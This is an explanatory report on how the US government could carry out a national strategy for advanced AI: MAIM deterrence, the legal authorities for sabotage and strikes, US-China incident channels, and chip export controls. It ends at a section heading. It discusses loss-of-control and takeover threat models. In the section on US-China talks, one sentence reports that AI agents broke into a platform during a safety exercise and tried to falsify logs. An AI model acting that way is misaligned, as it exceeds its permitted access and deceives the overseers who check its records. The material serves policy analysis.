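# How governments could put a national strategy for advanced AI risks into practice

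## What does a national strategy for advanced AI ask a government to do?

A national strategy for advanced AI is a state's plan for dealing with the most capable AI systems. It covers how to respond to rival states that build such systems, how to keep them away from people who would use them to kill, and how to use them to increase the state's own wealth and military strength. One of the most debated is an American proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, an AI data company. It proposes that states treat advanced AI much as they have treated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It lists many measures but names few of the offices that would carry them out. Whether the United States could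 act on the proposal depends on which agency holds each power and what law lets that agency use it.

### The basic terms

A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To create one, developers run enormous quantities of text through tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, while an automatic procedure adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model, called its weights. The model's behaviour comes from these weights rather than from instructions written line by line. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it, and remove its safeguards. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

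Compute is the processing power those chips supply for training and running AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects made in a handful of factories, so a government can count them and stop them at a border. The correlation is a limited guide to policy because it describes models from 2024 and earlier, and because a hostile group that steals finished weights needs far less compute than the developer who trained them.

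Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The US government now uses almost the same term for something much broader. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that this means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, which would include a spam filter. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), pointed out that the change is likely to cause confusion, because a federal document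 on "super intelligence" may concern a chatbot in a tax office rather than the kind of machine researchers mean, which nobody has yet built.

### Three threats and three lines of action

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the threat from rival states. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Their examples include sensors that expose nuclear submarines and a missile shield that could stop an enemy from striking back. Even without such a weapon, a country with more chips could out-produce one with fewer, because AI agents could do the work of skilled workers.

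AI could give rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, the expertise they lack. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had limited skill but killed 13 people when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. With step-by-step help from AI, a similar group might make a pathogen that spreads by itself. Power grids and waterworks are also vulnerable to cyberattacks because their operators often leave software unpatched for years rather than stop the system.

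The remaining threat is that humans lose control of AI. This could happen gradually, as companies and armies hand over decisions they can no longer follow, or suddenly, if one person releases a capable agent without safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research at a hundred times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a full-speed attempt would probably lead to loss of control. Officials in a race might accept that risk even if it were perhaps greater than one in ten, they warn, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Their figures for AI come from scenarios, not measurements. *Superintelligence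 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the danger seriously but reports the sceptics' answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow everything down.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three lines of action against these threats. One is deterrence, which means discouraging a rival state from a bid for AI dominance, in their version by threatening sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They would use deterrence against both superweapons and reckless recursive self-improvement of AI, since any state might fear that a rival's laboratory will produce either one.

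Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities, and the chips and weights behind them, from terrorists and other hostile actors. Governments would track chips, help companies guard their weights, and make sure public-facing models refuse to help with weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues set a deliberately modest security standard, under which weights should be safe from a well-funded terrorist group or an ideological insider. They consider it implausible to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, and that purging them would drive that talent abroad.

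Competitiveness means building the nation's own strength. The proposed measures include domestic chip factories, drones, visas for AI scientists, legal duties for AI agents and some way of sharing the gains from automation. Taiwan is the most urgent concern, because the West depends on it for high-end AI chips and a Chinese invasion would cut off the supply.

They choose a middle course on nearly every question. One such choice, which matters a great deal for the law, is to require licences for selling advanced chips but not for releasing models. They argue that good practice in AI safety changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead of licensing models, they would have the government test safeguards and have the law presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause grave harm.

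### The alternatives they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a hands-off policy, under which the government would not restrict developers, chips, or the publication of model weights. They think its supporters' claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers is plainly wrong for pathogens and old industrial systems, because a cure or a patch arrives long after the attack. The claim may be right for software that its makers update often.

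Among current proposals, the one from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, comes closest to a hands-off answer. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and asked why anyone would expect a concentrated power to be benevolent. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, summarised the idea as individuals, companies, governments and competing AI systems checking one another. Zuckerberg concedes that there are biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and asks for close collaboration between laboratories and government instead of a fixed review period. He wrote that even a one-month delay could put American leadership at risk. The Standard, in *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, noted that light rules for open-weight models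 would also help Meta against its competitors. Zuckerberg's argument is strong against tyranny and monopoly but much weaker against a virus, which a rival AI system cannot check once it is spreading.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium fails because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. This objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also reasons from self-interest, but argues that the payoffs depend on the size of the winner's advantage, each side's capacity, uncertainty, and how harmful each state believes a loss of control would be. If the perceived harm is great enough, a mutual halt serves each state's own interest, and the paper presents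 evidence that this perceived harm is rising. Verification would still be a problem.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that wary rivals would refuse any halt without a reliable way to detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage would push them to accept inspections. So both camps could accept a verified agreement, but they disagree about whether states would reach one without threats.

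Some in Washington have supported a government project to win a monopoly on advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would find the site, that missiles could reach it, and that China would not wait for the result. Supporters argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that democracies should build it first, and that a wide lead would give them room to slow down for safety.

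Supporters can also doubt that China would or could stop the project. The analyst Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage lacks the conditions that make nuclear deterrence hold, such as a clear red line. If Wildeford is right, a monopoly project becomes more feasible but no safer. The United States might still lose the race, as Rendall and colleagues point out, or provoke a war by racing, or win and then lose control of what it had built. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash programme could prompt it to start.

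### From strategy to tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for chip licences, but they don't say which body should be responsible for most of their other measures. BIS is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. The table lists the main measures, the kind of power each one needs, and the US body that holds that power.

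| Measure | Kind of power | US body |
|---|---|---|
| Watch rival AI projects | Intelligence | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Sabotage a rival's project, or threaten to | Force | The president, through US Cyber Command, the wider Department of War (formerly Defense), or the CIA for covert action |
| Agree on red lines, inspections and limits on publishing dangerous weights | Negotiation | The president and the State Department; the Senate for a treaty |
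| License and track advanced chips | Licensing | BIS |
| Warn developers about spies and hackers | Intelligence | NSA, Federal Bureau of Investigation, Department of Homeland Security |
| Test models and their safeguards | Negotiation now; licensing if tests became a condition of release | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests by agreement with developers |
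| Prosecute people who use AI for crime | Force (law enforcement) | Department of Justice |
| Make developers liable for grave misuse; set duties for AI agents | Lawmaking | Congress, state legislatures and the courts |
| Build chip factories at home | Spending | Congress, then the Commerce Department |
| Buy drones and bring AI into military command | Spending | Congress, then the Department of War |
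| Use AI to speed up science | Spending | Congress, then the Energy Department and its national laboratories |
| Admit foreign AI scientists | Licensing (visas) | State Department and Department of Homeland Security, within limits that Congress sets |
| Share the gains from automation | Taxing and spending | Congress and the Treasury |

The row on science reflects the government's plans more than those of Hendrycks and colleagues. It corresponds to the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump assigned to the Energy Department in November 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025).

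A president can use existing powers to order more spying on a foreign laboratory immediately and in secret. But a president cannot pay for a chip factory until Congress approves the money, and has no power to make a developer liable for a terrorist's acts. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on the executive, and competitiveness mainly on Congress. Nonproliferation needs both, and it also involves private companies, which hold most of the model weights.

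### The legal instruments and how long they last

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over a veto. It is the hardest instrument to obtain. It is also the hardest to remove because only a later statute can repeal it, though a court can refuse to enforce it if it violates the Constitution.

An agency writes a regulation under a power that a statute gives it. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final choice. This takes months or years, and a later administration normally has to repeat the procedure to repeal the regulation. Courts can strike down a regulation if the agency went beyond its statute, and Congress can cancel a recent one by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. Rules on military and foreign affairs, including many export rules, are exempt from much of this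 procedure, so agencies can issue and withdraw them faster.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump assigned several of the tasks in the table through Executive Order 14409, a written instruction to the executive branch. He told agencies to put the cyber defence of government systems first, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

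A president's order takes effect at once, but it cannot provide new funding or override a statute. The renaming order of September 2026, printed in the Hindustan Times as *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, ends with the usual limits: officials must follow existing law, they may spend only what Congress has provided, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court. Any later president can cancel an order with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI policy this way within days of taking office in January 2025, as he recalled in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

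A licence is an agency's permission for a particular party to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as shipping certain chips to a certain buyer. The agency can attach conditions and, within the rules, suspend or revoke it. A licence can last only as long as the regulation and statute behind it. Without that legal backing, an agency cannot require a licence for an activity, even a dangerous one.

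Congress lets agencies spend money through statutes called appropriations, many of which last only one year. If Congress does not renew a budget item, an agency can keep its full legal powers but lose the staff to use them, without any announcement.

A voluntary agreement needs only the consent of those who sign it, and any of them can usually withdraw. On the day of the renaming order, the leaders of six technology companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised clients to take them seriously because such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

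## Who would carry out deterrence, and under what authority?

A US president already has the power to order most of what deterrence involves. But MAIM, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, also requires that the rival believe a bid for AI dominance would lead to sabotage, and that American officials recognise such a bid before it succeeds.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the United States and China already live under MAIM, whether or not either has adopted it as policy. Each has reason to fear the other's bid for superintelligence and the means to stop it, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. A government planning such a project should therefore expect a rival to sabotage it before it is finished. On this view, states don't need a treaty, only a shared understanding of their situation.

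A state might try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could attack them before they were finished.

The response would begin quietly and grow harsher if the project continued. Cold War strategists called such a sequence an escalation ladder. This one starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which the attacker hides its role. The next steps are cyberattacks the victim can plainly see, then physical strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Under this proposal, physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

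Rivals would also have to work to keep the standoff stable. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify data centres. Each side would tell the other which acts would provoke which response, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Developers would build large data centres far from cities. Rivals would open their sites to inspection so that each side could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

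### From a warning to a decision

Suppose US intelligence finds signs that a rival state is about to automate its AI research at one large site. The NSA would search intercepted communications, the CIA would question its human sources, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would study satellite images. Specialists at the Energy Department could judge whether the site's power supply fits a large training run. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would combine their findings into one assessment and state how confident the analysts are and where they disagree.

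An intelligence agency would have trouble being confident that a laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. Satellites can show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips are computing. A laboratory could move from assisted research into a recursion just by having its staff review less of the work, and nothing outside the building would change. The agency would need a source inside to tell the difference.

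AI may introduce its own errors into the assessment. Three Democratic senators asked for investigations after a press report that false, possibly AI-generated information had entered intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific and led to an aborted military operation. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they were especially worried about intelligence that might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. The senators released no evidence independently confirming the incident, but their worry applies directly here, where a mistaken report could start a war with China.

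The assessment would then go to the National Security Council, which brings together the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, war, energy and the Treasury. The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise it. The council's staff prepare options, but the council commands no forces. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI created in October 2026, might also take part.

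These officials would have different priorities. An intelligence agency may oppose sabotage because acting on secret access to a project often exposes that access, and the government can then no longer monitor the project. The State Department would consider whether a private warning might work, how allies would react, and how to defend the decision at the United Nations. Military planners would have to estimate how the rival might retaliate. The president would make the final decision, and the choice of method would determine which law applied.

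### The law at each rung

| Action | Who acts | Main US authority | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | NSA, CIA and other intelligence agencies | National Security Act of 1947; Executive Order 12333 | Continuing duty to inform the intelligence committees |
| Covert sabotage | Normally the CIA | 50 U.S.C. 3093, with a written presidential finding | Intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts |
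| Military cyber operation, secret or open | US Cyber Command | 10 U.S.C. 394 | Defence committees, within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive, and in quarterly briefings |
| Physical strike | Armed forces | The president's power as commander in chief, or an authorisation from Congress | Written report within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution |
| Prolonged hostilities | Armed forces | Declaration of war or authorisation from Congress | Further reports at least every six months |

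50 U.S.C. 3093 defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. Espionage falls outside the definition because its main purpose is to collect information. Before a covert action, the president must approve a finding, a written determination that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written version can follow within 48 hours, but a finding cannot approve an operation that has already happened. A finding also cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a US statute, though the provision does not mention international law.

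In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The president can also delay the report, but must explain the delay later. Congress cannot veto a finding, but it can refuse to fund the operation.

Cyber Command could carry out much the same sabotage without a presidential finding. Under 10 U.S.C. 394, the defence secretary may conduct cyber operations, including secret ones, when "appropriately authorized". Congress classed these secret operations as traditional military activity, which the covert-action statute exempts. The secretary would then notify the armed services and appropriations committees rather than the intelligence committees, often only afterwards. A president who wanted fewer legislators to know beforehand would have a reason to choose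 the military.

Operations under the military route must serve to defend the United States and its allies, so government lawyers would have to explain how acting against a foreign laboratory that has attacked nobody meets that requirement. They could start from the statute's list of permitted purposes, which includes deterring hostilities.

For a physical strike, the president would have to comply with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which calls for consultation with Congress "in every possible instance" before US forces enter hostilities. Without congressional approval, the forces must withdraw after 60 days, or 90 if the president certifies that they need the extra time to withdraw safely. Presidents of both parties have argued that they may order short, limited strikes without a vote, and courts have usually declined to intervene. Donald Trump ordered strikes on three Iranian nuclear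 sites in June 2025 and reported to Congress afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to this campaign, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The Justice Department has counted the risk of escalation among the factors that decide whether a strike is a war that only Congress can authorise, and that risk would be far greater against China.

International law is a larger obstacle. No general treaty bans peacetime spying, but in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that states may not coerce one another over matters each has a right to decide for itself. Sabotage that aims to make a country abandon its AI research looks much like this kind of coercion. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation short of force also violates a separate rule of sovereignty.

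Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force against another state. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. MAIM depends on states declaring such readiness, so its most forceful measures are legally doubtful even if no state ever carries them out.

The main exception to the UN Charter's ban on force is self-defence. Article 51 allows it "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model does not meet either condition. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

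Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate defence. They expect norms to shift as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but current law does not reflect this view. The argument also applies to the United States. By their own account, most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the leading ones are American, so Beijing could use the same reasoning to justify attacking a data centre in Texas.

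### Would the threat work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible. He says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja had already replied to an earlier RAND paper that Mazarr co-wrote. They point out that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

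Part of this disagreement is about how much an attacker must destroy. One successful operation might ruin a training run, but to stop a determined country from starting another, the attacker might have to damage much of its AI industry. In that case, Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets would be right.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the Iran war of 2026 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A state under attack therefore treated civilian computing as a military target, but the testimony does not describe the damage. The sites were also close to Iran and in countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was retaliating in an open war, not trying to halt an AI project. The attacks make it more plausible that missiles can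 reach data centres, but they provide little evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would dare to strike the other's territory, or whether such a threat would change anyone's plans.

A threat of sabotage also requires a visible trigger. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had built relatively cheaply. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, takes this for a race to superintelligence, and attacks. Monitoring also means watching at least a dozen American developers or their Chinese counterparts, and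 the country being watched cannot easily tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or stealing its technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that fear and bad information could lead to an attack even without the doctrine, but a state that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it has more ways to act on a false alarm. The inspections they expect the threat to bring about would help, but governments would first have to get through a period without them.

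Critics also object that governments have not agreed on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, but argue that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. They note that American generals have suggested a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. However, an intelligence recursion may be harder to detect than a power grid failure, because people outside a laboratory may not notice when humans stop directing its research.

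David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Mazarr expects progress to be slower still, with thousands of small steps and uneven results across fields. On his account, no single moment would give one country absolute power, so none would justify a strike. Deterrence by sabotage works best between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to detect it and act.

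Even successful sabotage might only delay a project. The RAND paper pointed out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might do this, but argue that the threat would still force them to spend money on protection and might steer them towards less risky methods. They add that if such a state refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn how far it was willing to go. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can build something more stable. A delay serves that aim only if governments use it to negotiate.

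*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) does not require the victim to know who attacked, since the risk of sabotage deters by itself. It also says that early, limited attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This is a weak point in the argument, because an anonymous attack makes a poor warning and the victim may even mistake it for an accident. If the United States wanted China to understand the warning, it would have to give up some of the secrecy that covert action is meant to provide.

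Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace during the Cold War. Each side could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM rewards striking first. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with mutual promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep pace in AI and, above all, make its computing and infrastructure hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also see a more resilient AI industry as a way to discourage conflict.

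Mazarr advises governments to disperse, hide and harden data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying them because they regard it as a provocation. The Pentagon is already moving some way towards dispersal. Stanley described plans for small military computing units that troops can move easily and replace if an enemy destroys them. Mazarr acknowledges a weakness in his plan: promises mean little between governments that distrust each other, and a sudden breakthrough could bring back the fear of defeat that he hopes gradual progress will prevent.

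### What the Pentagon has prepared

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study some of these questions in advance. The annual defence act, reproduced in part in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the defence secretary to set up a committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its members must assess whether adversaries are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), analyse the threat and develop options for defending against it. They must also write a policy for the Pentagon's use of systems more advanced than any that now exist. Officials would need the same analysis to define a red line or plan sabotage, though Congress did not tell the committee to do either.

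It is unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of 30 June that the Pentagon had established it or that it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that neither has happened. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask for a briefing on the plans. Stanley, whose office gives him a seat on the committee, did not mention it in his written testimony in May, six weeks after the deadline.

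The committee has no staff or budget of its own and expires at the end of 2027. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and they worry that its senior members will leave the work to subordinates. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would give the Pentagon a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

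### Talking to Beijing

Washington and Beijing have made more visible progress on warning each other about accidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade official Jamieson Greer met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents.

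Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel for AI incidents and did not specify which incidents would trigger it or what information the two sides would share.

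Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in the preparatory talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. This arrangement gives the dialogue powerful sponsors who already know each other, but it also ties AI safety to tariff disputes. Bessent's department, the Treasury, also doesn't test AI models or have authority over Cyber Command.

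The two governments had scheduled their next exchange for November. In a speech that month, Bessent described the dialogue as already begun and said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the meeting as due and reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place before the month ended.

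US and Chinese defence officials held the first session of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two sides are preparing a memorandum on preventing crises. In a MAIM crisis, this group might matter more than the AI dialogue because it connects the people who would have to explain a missile launch or a military cyberattack.

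The AI channel cannot work until each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. In the United States, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, during a safety exercise, and tried to falsify the logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

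Older agreements show how to make such a channel more dependable. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, which gave officials a defined trigger. From 1987 they added permanent centres, staffed day and night, to exchange routine notices. Regular traffic kept the equipment working and made urgent messages easier to interpret. The AI channel so far has no published trigger or known staff.

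A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. Beijing suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but UA.News reports that they made only limited use of it afterwards. Sabotage would also strain the AI channel. If a Chinese training run failed mysteriously, officials in Beijing might call to ask whether the United States had sabotaged it. An American official who knew about a covert operation would have to lie or refuse to answer, and either response would make Beijing less likely to trust the next call.

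Inspection could reduce the need for such calls. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, member states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and shared the images. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for openness about data centres. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. Aerial photographs would also show only where a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses.

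Nuclear inspectors count warheads, missiles or uranium on site. Inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a dangerous model the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to examine the computations, and no developer or government wants to show its code to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI system to examine the code and report only whether the site complies with the agreement, an idea they call speculative. Both governments would have to trust the same AI system, and AI Frontiers warned that it might not be ready until too late in the race for inspection to matter.

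## How do governments control the export of AI chips?

Nobody may ship the most advanced American-designed AI chips to China without a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The requirement also applies to foreign companies, such as a Taiwanese factory or a Malaysian reseller. Of the nonproliferation measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, chip export controls have the firmest legal basis. They want these controls partly to keep compute from terrorists. The US government designed the existing ones to slow China's military and AI progress, so most disputes about them concern the rivalry between the two countries.

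### The machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permanently authorizes the US Commerce Department to control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Like other foreign-affairs rules, these can change quickly, and the Act exempts Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual kind of lawsuit against a regulation. A person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

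The EAR still apply after goods leave the United States, including to re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so many would fall outside US control without this rule.

BIS uses two kinds of list. The first, the Commerce Control List, describes goods. For AI chips, it uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative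 to their area.

The Entity List names companies and institutions. A supplier needs a licence to send them goods that anyone else could buy freely, in many cases even ordinary office computers. Officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must all agree to remove one.

When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS passes the application to the Departments of State, War and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president. The result depends heavily on the review policy for the product and destination. A licence requirement is close to a ban under a "presumption of denial" and close to a formality under a "presumption of approval", while "case-by-case" review gives officials wide discretion.

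BIS can also send an export control officer, an agent posted to an embassy, to inspect the buyer before BIS grants the licence or after the goods arrive. These end-use checks need the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits, so BIS cannot make surprise inspections.

### One shipment from order to delivery

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, and a server manufacturer installs them in 250 servers, eight to a server. Before anything ships, the seller checks the buyer against the Entity List and asks who owns it. This is the easiest stage for a smuggler to exploit, because a new company with a plausible website can place the order on behalf of someone in China.

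Since November 2026 the seller has also needed a licence for Malaysia, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Reviewers see the buyer's paperwork and whatever the intelligence agencies know about the buyer. A freight company then carries the servers, perhaps through a warehouse in a third country, where someone can change the documents or labels. In a Texas case that prosecutors announced in December 2025, the accused allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

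After delivery, the company might sell some of the servers to a broker. An inspector who visits a year later might find empty racks, even though all 250 machines were there in the first month. But inspections are rare, and the owner usually knows when to expect them.

A developer in Beijing can also use the chips over the internet while they stay in Johor. This was generally lawful until November 2026, so a Chinese company could rent chips that it was forbidden to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that a company renting out computing power exports nothing, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology (The Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

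### From the first controls to the rules of December 2026

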